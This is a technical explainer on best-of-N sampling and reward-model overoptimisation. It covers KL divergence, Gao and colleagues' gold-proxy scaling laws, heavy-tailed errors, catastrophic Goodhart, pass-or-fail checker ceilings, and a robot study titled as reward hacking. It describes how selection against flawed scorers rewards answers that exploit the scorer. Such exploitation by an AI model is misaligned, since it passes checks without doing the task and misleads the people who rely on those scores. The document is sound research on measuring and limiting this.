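The KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is about 3.17 nats for N = 64 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence.

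Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. In the running example, if only final answers count and the scorer ranks A first, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula is much more accurate for long texts, since a policy rarely generates the same one twice.

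### Measuring the rise and fall

Mapping how true quality changes under selection would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which defined the true objective. They took pairs of answers written by the policy and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected answers with each proxy and recorded the winners' gold scores, on a scale where the policy's average answer scores 0.

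With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constant α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score would peak at about 1,400 samples and lose its whole gain at about 200 billion. The decline is slow because d grows only with the square root of log N. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000.

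The αd term is consistent with the winner's curse, because in the normal example, quality also rises roughly in proportion to d. The researchers attributed the βd² term mainly to extremal failures, where the proxy scores answers unlike those in its training data. This plausibly explains the curve, but they did not test it separately.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores held up better under heavy selection. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the standard 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher score. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

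Because the peak depends on the scorer, no single number of samples is a safe limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that reward model errors begin to dominate somewhere beyond 64 to 256 samples, but that range is at best a rough guide.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons may not show how much selection a scorer can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, regardless of size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studied reward models that express their judgements in text, found that accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict the quality of a policy trained against the model. Larger reward models did produce better policies. The two findings are not directly comparable because the 2026 study used training instead of best-of-N.

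### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also used the same proxies for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights. The gold score again rose and fell, but along a different curve, d(α − β log d), and both the rise and the fall took much more KL divergence than with best-of-N. Best-of-N stays close to the original policy, while reinforcement learning repeatedly modifies the latest version of it. Some of those changes increase the divergence without affecting either score. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

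Best-of-N and reinforcement learning look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but reached a higher peak gold score. In the WebGPT experiments, by contrast, human judges preferred best-of-64 to reinforcement learning against the same reward model. One possible reason is that the reward model's training data came mostly from the original policy and from best-of-N, which may have made it more robust to best-of-N than to reinforcement learning. Another is that 64 attempts could visit many more websites than one.

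### What a synthetic gold standard can show

Because a gold model can score hundreds of thousands of answers cheaply, researchers can use it to measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, but not how far that source departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, and note that human labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

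One example from their experiment is the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was the correct one, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, so selection had clearly gone wrong on this question. The best of 30,000 was a wrong answer about potholes, but its gold score was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

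The gold and proxy models may also share errors, since all of them used the GPT-3 architecture. A shared error would not appear as a gap between their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences too complex for the proxy to capture. The difference in size helps but does not guarantee that the two models make different errors.

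Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They collected 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the value of N that gave the highest average gold score. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M, which explained 99.2% of its variation for the smallest proxy, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. The first two fits are too close to establish the exact curve, but both imply that each further gain requires many times more data.

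They also derive the square-root law from a simple model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In this model, no selection method with a KL divergence of K can raise the average true reward by more than σ√(2K). For best-of-100, that limit is 2.69 standard deviations, and a perfect scorer achieves 2.51. The amount of data also limits the improvement, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in the model, provide no information about any others. Once K exceeds roughly log M, additional selection pressure can raise the true reward only a little further.

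### Experiments with checkable answers

Questions with known answers don't need a gold model, because answers can be checked for correctness directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to select among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Accuracy also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the competition problems of MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on the difficult reasoning tasks of BBH-Hard. The fall is therefore not just an artefact of using one reward model to judge another. Its size depends heavily on how well the reward model suits the task.

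An informal experiment on competition mathematics also tested an adversarial scorer. Weak models such as Zephyr 1.6B wrote solutions, and the experimenter trained classifiers to distinguish reasoning that led to correct answers from reasoning that did not. As N increased, the share of correct answers among the solutions the classifiers scored highest often rose and then fell, even though the classifiers had been trained on solutions to the same kind of problem.

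To make the scorer adversarial, the experimenter combined the weak classifier's score with a more reliable one:

score = (1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score.

The strong score came either from a classifier built on a better mathematical model or from the answer key. At ε = 0, only the weak score counts. As ε increases, the combined score increasingly favours solutions the strong score marks as wrong. Even a very small ε made correctness drop sharply but hardly changed the winners' weak scores, so anyone monitoring only the weak score would have noticed almost nothing. In a large batch, several solutions have nearly the same weak score, so a slight bias against correct ones is enough to determine which wins.

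The experimenter cautioned that this set-up is artificial, because developers would rarely have reason to use a scorer that imitates a weaker one while favouring bad reasoning. Best-of-N also does not reproduce what happens when a model trains against such a scorer. In the experiment, selection did harm even though the policy was not adversarial, and drawing fewer samples would have limited the damage.

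## How the top of the score distribution decides whether more samples help

Best-of-N uses scores only to rank answers, so whether more samples help depends on how good the answers are at each rank, especially near the top. *Whether or Where?* uses this to derive when best-of-N keeps improving, levels off or gets worse.

### Quality at each score rank

As in the derivation of the KL formula, every answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, so an answer with u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the policy's answers. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. If quality just means correctness, Q(u) is the share of answers at that rank that are correct.

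The winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), because an answer at rank u beats the N − 1 others with probability u^(N−1) and any of the N samples could be the winner. The winner's average quality is therefore

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

In the running example, one scorer ranks the rare wrong answer C first and the correct answer A second. C fills the top 5% of ranks and A the next 30%, so Q is 1 between 0.65 and 0.95 and 0 elsewhere. The integral is 0.95^N − 0.65^N, the same probability that the formula from Beirami and colleagues gives. This probability is highest at N = 6.

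As N grows, the highest-scoring sample tends to come from a smaller part of the top of the score distribution. It falls in the top 1/N about 63% of the time and in the top 5/N more than 99% of the time. At N = 64, it falls in the top 1% nearly half the time.

The value of one more sample follows the same pattern:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new sample changes the result only if it outscores the current best. For any rank u, u^N is the chance that all N earlier samples fall below it, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one lands above it. Their product is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so going from 9 samples to 10 helps if quality rises with score around the 90th percentile, and going from 999 to 1,000 helps if it does so around the 99.9th.

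Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it scores a good answer above a bad one. That figure is an average over all ranks, so a fault confined to the top hardly changes it. Suppose an answer's chance of being correct equals its percentile rank, so that answers at the 70th percentile are correct 70% of the time. The reward model then scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one 83% of the time. Now suppose that the top 1% of answers are all wrong and nothing else changes. The ranking accuracy falls only to 81%, but best-of-N almost always picks a wrong answer when N is large.

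| N | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy if the top 1% are all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% |
| 100 | 99% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | under 0.01% |

### What a very high score implies about quality

The shape of Q near the top depends on what kind of errors the scorer makes. Suppose the score is S = R + E, where the true quality R lies between fixed limits and the error E is independent of it. In the simplest case R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To reach a score of s, a correct answer needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong one needs an error of s. If f is the probability density of the errors, Bayes' rule gives

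odds of being correct at score s = overall odds × f(s − 1) / f(s).

Whether more samples help depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1. If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the ratio of the two densities is e^((2s − 1)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit as s increases. With Laplace errors of scale b, the density falls by the same factor with every extra unit, so the ratio stays at e^(1/b) once s passes 1. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow Student's t distribution, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, and the ratio falls back towards 1 as s increases.

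The table shows the chance that an answer is correct if 30% of the policy's answers are. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace errors a scale of 1, and the heavy-tailed errors follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.)

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 54% | 57% |
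| 5 | 97% | 54% | 48% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 54% | 39% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 54% | 31% |

Since the winning score rises with N, the columns also show how best-of-N behaves as N grows. With normal errors, quality keeps rising towards the best possible, although the share of wrong answers falls more slowly than any power of N. With Laplace errors, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the policy's own average, because an extremely high score indicates a large error and reveals little about quality. So if some moderate N does better than a single sample, some finite N must be best. For a policy that is right half the time, *Whether or Where?* calculates that the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five.

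Simulations with up to 512 samples, run at six levels of correlation between score and quality, mostly agreed with the theory. Normal errors never produced a decline in quality, and Laplace errors never produced a statistically clear one. Errors from t distributions with six or fewer degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six levels. With 30 degrees of freedom, 512 samples were too few to show the decline that must eventually occur in theory.

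A higher correlation made the decline later and smaller but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, quality peaked at N = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. The drop after the peak shrank from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where the best possible answer scores 1.73 and the average answer scores 0.

### Larger errors on bad answers

These results assume that the reward model's errors are equally large for good and bad answers. But a reward model might score clear solutions consistently and muddled ones erratically. In that case, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than picking an answer at random.

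Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Correct answers again make up 30% of the total. An answer that scores 2 is correct 49% of the time. At a score of 4, this drops to 20%, below the policy's average of 30%, and at 5 it is 5%. This happens because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the score, at a rate set by the standard deviation, while a difference in means changes it only in proportion to the score. At extreme scores, the difference in spread therefore always outweighs the difference in means.

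*Whether or Where?* proves a general version. If errors are normally distributed and their spread is greatest at one level of quality, best-of-N converges to answers of that quality. In simulations where errors grew as quality fell, quality clearly declined within 512 samples at four of the six levels of correlation, after peaking at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32. The largest fall was 1.94, which left the selected answers worse than random ones, since the best possible quality was 1.73 and a random pick averaged 0. In one of the declining cases, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

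The failure can be less severe when the error depends on quality in a different way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example where true quality is normally distributed with mean 0, and only answers within one unit of the mean have any error in their scores. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the answers with extremely high scores have an average quality of 0, because an answer that scores that high is most likely a mediocre one with a large positive error.

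### Competition between right and wrong answers

When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct sample outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses this comparison to sort the possible effects of more samples into four patterns.

Accuracy rises from N = 1 to N = 2 exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For large N, accuracy depends on whether the scores of correct or wrong answers extend further at the top. If both sets of scores are normal, the means (μc for correct answers and μw for wrong ones) determine whether accuracy rises at first, and the standard deviations (σc and σw) determine what happens at large N.

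| As N grows | Means | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises towards 100% | μc > μw | σc ≥ σw |
| Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0 | μc > μw | σc < σw |
| Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | μc < μw | σc > σw |
| Accuracy falls towards 0 | μc < μw | σc ≤ σw |

The second row is over-optimisation. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the wrong answers' maximum starts lower but climbs faster. Setting the two maxima equal gives

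μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n),

and solving for n gives the turning scale

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

n* is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. With a gap of 1 between the means and σc = 1, it is about 7 if σw = 1.5 and about 268,000 if σw = 1.2.

Wrong answers catch up at the turning scale, but accuracy does not necessarily peak there. The turning scale and the peak agreed well in the paper's simulations, and they agree in the first case here, where accuracy peaks at about six samples if 30% of samples are correct. They are far apart in the second case, where accuracy peaks at about 61% after about 120 samples and falls to about 42% by 268,000. When the two spreads are similar, n* can therefore be a very poor guide to how many samples to take, although it correctly indicates that accuracy will decline slowly.

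An imperfect scorer slows improvement even when a correct answer would eventually get the top score given enough samples. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, approaches 100% exponentially fast as N grows. But with normally distributed scores, the failure rate of best-of-N falls only roughly as a power of N, because each new sample can also add a high-scoring wrong answer.

### How often quality can change direction

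Khalaf and colleagues state a general theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection pressure increases, as it does in all four patterns. The theorem covers best-of-N and a family of related methods. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking, and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking".

The theorem assumes that no two answers have the same proxy score. Scores are converted to ranks, so a single sample's rank is uniform between 0 and 1. The strength of selection is θ, and the selected rank u has density p_θ(u). When θ increases, the ratio of the new density to the old must rise with u, which shifts probability towards higher ranks. The derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ must also rise with u. Best-of-N, with θ = N, meets both conditions. The true reward need only be bounded and non-negative, and depend on the rank.

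This last assumption is too weak. Suppose answers are wrong in the bottom half of ranks, correct from there to the 99th percentile, wrong up to the 99.99th and correct above that. Then

V(N) = 0.99^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.9999^N.

Accuracy rises to 93% at N = 6, falls below 6% at N = 500, and is above 99.9% at N = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function of u to a function that changes with θ.

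*Whether or Where?* shows that the curve V(N) never has more turning points than Q(u), so extra samples can smooth away a rise or fall in quality but can't create one. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V either does the same or moves in only one direction. Methods such as HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues use to look for the best N, rely on V having only one peak. But the curves for a group of easy questions and a group of hard ones could each have a single peak while their average has two.

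### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers who train a policy against a reward model commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original policy, hoping to limit how far the new policy can exploit the reward model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail completely when the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail, because some policy then achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

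The construction makes very rare, very high-scoring answers more common. Suppose the original policy's score exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. One answer in a million scores above 1,000, and those answers average 2,000. If training makes them one answer in a hundred, the average score rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. Making answers that score above a million appear once in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the score distribution has light tails, as a normal distribution does, a policy that stays very close to the original can improve the average score only slightly.

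Almost all of the new policy's answers are the same as before, so if true quality is not also heavy-tailed, its average hardly changes while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They show that the KL penalty would not prevent training from finding such a policy, but not that training would find one.

Best-of-N cannot exploit the size of a score in this way because it uses only the order of the answers. But Kwa and colleagues also analyze selection that accepts only answers above a certain score. They prove that as this threshold rises, average quality returns to that of the original policy if errors are independent and have much heavier tails than quality does. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. Best-of-N shows a similar contrast between normal and heavy-tailed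 errors.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined the scores of two reward models. The smaller one, built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, which are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, scored the same kind of sequences and 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on Llama's texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a real policy never writes anything like those sequences.

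Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for Llama's texts. Because this sequence was so improbable, a policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats, yet its average score would be only 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so a higher-scoring one may exist.

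Scores that look normally distributed suggest that the errors also have light tails, but they do not show that the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depended on quality, which would explain why quality fell despite the light tails. This fits the examples above, where normally distributed errors that vary with quality are enough to cause harm.

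### How often more samples do harm

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports how often real scores meet the conditions for an eventual decline. It used six reward models to score the collection from Brown and colleagues, which has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the wider spread.

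If scores were exactly normal, accuracy in all of those cases would eventually fall towards zero. Over the range tested, however, average accuracy rose. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it went from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. On the subset of problems where over-optimisation did occur, it fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Wrong answers therefore commonly have more widely spread scores, but in many cases the resulting decline in accuracy may begin beyond 8,192 samples, or never begin because the highest scores don't follow the normal curve.

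*Whether or Where?* looked for declines in a public collection of answers by four models from 2024, with 32 answers to each prompt. Thirteen reward models scored them on five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and Python programming. In 59 of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming.

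Only one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a statistically clear rise in accuracy followed by a fall. Accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With three others, accuracy clearly fell from the first extra sample. By N = 32, it had fallen by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, so even a very large reward model can reduce accuracy.

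The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more likely to be valid Python and to include a description of what the function does. This correlation does not establish that these features raised the scores. The results also depended on which policy wrote the code. The answers that Eurus scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 13 percentage points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

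The faults at the top in these six were easy to spot because the six ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, which is close to guessing or worse. Across all 65 pairs, low ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on N would help almost as well as directly measuring the top eighth did. The simulations show that a scorer can rank most pairs correctly and still fail at the top, but this collection contains no clear example of such a scorer.

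A second experiment sampled up to 256 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on grade-school problems and the harder MATH-500. Four reward models scored the answers, and none showed a statistically clear decline when given both question and answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* reported a fall of nearly eight points on grade-school problems, but it used a different policy and up to 512 samples.

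The exception came when the researchers removed the question and gave the reward models only the answer. On MATH-500, accuracy with Tulu-3 8B then peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by N = 256. The clear decline disappeared when they instead replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]" and kept the usual conversation layout. The change of format may therefore have mattered more than the missing question. Reward models can apparently become unreliable at the top of the score distribution when text is in an unfamiliar format.

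### A robot with a faulty simulator

These tests measured whether answers were correct. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, the scorer also had to keep a simulated robot from breaking safety rules, such as those against touching obstacles or people's hands. The policy turned camera images and written instructions into movements, proposing up to 75 short sequences at each decision. A second simulator predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately made this simulator inaccurate, either by adding errors of around 10 cm to the positions of objects or by making the robot's arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands.

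In some groups of tasks, more candidates led to more violations. On the hardest tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, violations rose from 10% of attempts at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75. On a banana-placing task, they rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50, though each setting had only ten attempts.

The researchers chose these examples because they showed the effect. Over all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, the violation rate fell slightly, from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. A perfect simulator would have cut it to 4.5%. On average, the faulty scorer lost most of the possible safety gain but did not make the robot more dangerous.

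The kind of violation changed more than the number of violations. An unsafe movement can get the top score because its predicted progress outweighs its predicted violation, or because the scorer predicts no violation. The robot chose more movements of the second kind as N grew. The count rose from 17 at N = 5 to 50 at N = 75 when the arm responded too weakly in the simulator, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

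Discarding every movement the scorer predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. When the researchers applied this rule to saved decisions with errors in object positions, the number of unsafe movements chosen rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Some of that increase could have come from counting more decisions, because the researchers excluded decisions where no candidate looked safe, and these are rarer with more candidates. Still, a filter based on the scorer's predictions cannot remove a violation that the scorer fails to predict.

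### Why tests at small N cannot guarantee safety at large N

None of these experiments can rule out a decline in accuracy at larger N than they tested. If two scorers have the same Q(u) everywhere except in the top share δ of ranks, their accuracies at N samples differ by at most the chance that at least one of the N samples comes from that top share. That chance is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is never more than Nδ.

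Suppose one answer in a million scores above all the others and is always wrong. With up to 1,000 samples per question, best-of-N seldom draws one of these answers, so they lower its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, far too little for most tests to detect. With a million samples, it returns one of them 63% of the time, and with ten million, almost always.

*Whether or Where?* proves that for any quality curve, any number of samples K and any margin of error, however small, there is another curve whose results stay within that margin for every N up to K, but whose quality returns to the policy's average as N grows. Mixing a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into otherwise normal ones has this effect, and a smaller share only delays the decline.

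A pool of 256 answers per question can support an estimate of V(N) only up to N = 256. Testing more questions makes that estimate more precise but doesn't extend its range. To estimate V(N) for larger N, developers have to make assumptions about errors they haven't observed. The same limit applies to any cap on N they choose from the pool. If the curve is still rising at 256, the pool gives them no reason to believe that 10,000 samples would be better.

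## Pass-or-fail checkers and the ceiling they set

A checker that only accepts or rejects answers doesn't rank them, so the developer can't pick the one with the highest score. The developer can instead draw answers one at a time, return the first one the checker accepts, and give up after N attempts. This can also correct the policy's most common mistake, but each new attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

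### The success formula

Let p be the chance that a sample is correct. The checker accepts a correct sample with probability τ, the true-acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false-acceptance rate. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. The checker accepts a sample, correct or not, with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

The procedure succeeds on attempt k if the checker rejects the first k − 1 samples and the next one is correct and accepted. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) · a. Adding these up for k from 1 to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is

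P(success) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for a procedure that draws all N samples and picks an accepted answer at random. The two procedures are equivalent because picking an accepted answer at random is the same as shuffling the samples and taking the first accepted one.

The first factor, a/s, is the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. It does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the N samples, and it approaches 1 as N grows. More samples therefore bring the success rate closer to a/s but never above it.

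The ceiling is easier to see in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × τ/f.

Suppose the checker in the running example accepts the correct answer, A, 90% of the time and each wrong answer 5% of the time. It multiplies the odds by 18, from 3:7 to 54:7, so the ceiling is 88.5%. The policy's favourite wrong answer, B, makes up 45% of samples but only 7% of what the checker accepts. (A checker that shared the policy's preference for B would do much worse.)

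The same checker is far less useful on a question that the policy gets right only 1% of the time. The odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, so the ceiling is about 15%.

| N | Coverage, p = 30% | Success, p = 30% | Coverage, p = 1% | Success, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 88.5% | 63% | 15% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 88.5% | almost 100% | 15% |

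With 100 sampled answers to the hard question, the procedure returns a wrong answer 84% of the time. The checker would have to accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers for the ceiling to reach 90%.

Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is the false-acceptance rate. With few samples, a checker that accepts some wrong answers can therefore look exact.

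Once the checker has accepted an answer, more samples for that question are wasted. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same success rate as using a fixed budget and saved 5–25% of that budget. Using the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

### Stricter checking

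Many checkers score each answer and accept it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both τ and f, and the ceiling rises if f falls by a larger factor. For example, a stricter setting might lower τ from 0.9 to 0.6 and f from 0.05 to 0.01. The ceiling on the hard question would rise from 15% to 38%, but the average number of samples needed to get an accepted answer, 1/s, would grow from 17 to 63.

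*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how accuracy changes as the threshold rises. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, a high enough threshold accepts only correct answers. Otherwise τ and f both shrink towards zero, and the limit of their ratio determines the final accuracy. Best-of-N with the same scorer approaches the same final accuracy, though under weak assumptions it needs more samples to reach a given accuracy below that limit.

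As with best-of-N, it is hard to predict that limit from results at small budgets. On one grade-school problem, Dorner and colleagues saw different scorers improve at nearly the same rate at first and then diverge.

The best threshold also depends on how many attempts are available. Iyengar used public data in which an AI agent tried to fix real software bugs and a language model judged the fixes. With one attempt per bug, returning every fix unchecked solved 32.5% of the bugs. Returning only fixes to which the judge gave a probability of at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar also fitted a planning method to a small labelled sample, and it chose no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

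Wrongly rejecting correct answers lowers the ceiling as well as causing delay. If the checker in the running example accepted correct answers 45% of the time instead of 90%, with f unchanged, the ceiling would fall from 88.5% to 79%. Such rejections are common in practice. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one.

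### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) first drew attention to this ceiling with experiments on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Each has its original tests and a much larger extended set. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended ones. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

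Programs that wrongly passed the original tests often contained ordinary errors. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other programs failed on empty inputs or were too slow on large ones. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

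Programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong even after passing the tests, which limits how far extra samples can make up for a weaker model. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, and only 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, no number of samples lets the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they drew. Weak tests on some tasks caused most of the effect, so better tests would shrink it.

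Iyengar describes a replication of this result, with correlations of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across 10 on MBPP. Iyengar's false-positive rate rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, which looks like the opposite trend because the two papers measure different rates. Iyengar's rate is f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong.

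Both can be true at once. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of f, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often, perhaps because they are closer to being right, but it writes far fewer of them.

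Iyengar found that recalibration removes the effect for scorers with a threshold. The comparison used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 answers from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and the number fell to 9 of 19, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. A test suite has no threshold to adjust, so developers who rely on one need to measure f again when they switch to a stronger model.

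### When a wrong answer is worse than none

The formula counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. In many uses a wrong answer is worse, since a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than an admission of failure. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a value of 1, no accepted program a value of 0, and an accepted wrong program a penalty between 0 and 8. They replayed 200 samples per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

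This limit comes from mixing easy and hard questions, because the questions that remain after several rejections are mostly hard. A single question has no such limit, because its precision is the same on every attempt, and if one attempt is worth making, the next one is too.

Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.87 on 58% of tasks and 0.13 on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These values imply the following for tasks with no accepted program so far.

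| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Chance of accepting a correct program | Chance of accepting a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than correct. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does more than about five times as much, the model is not worth using.

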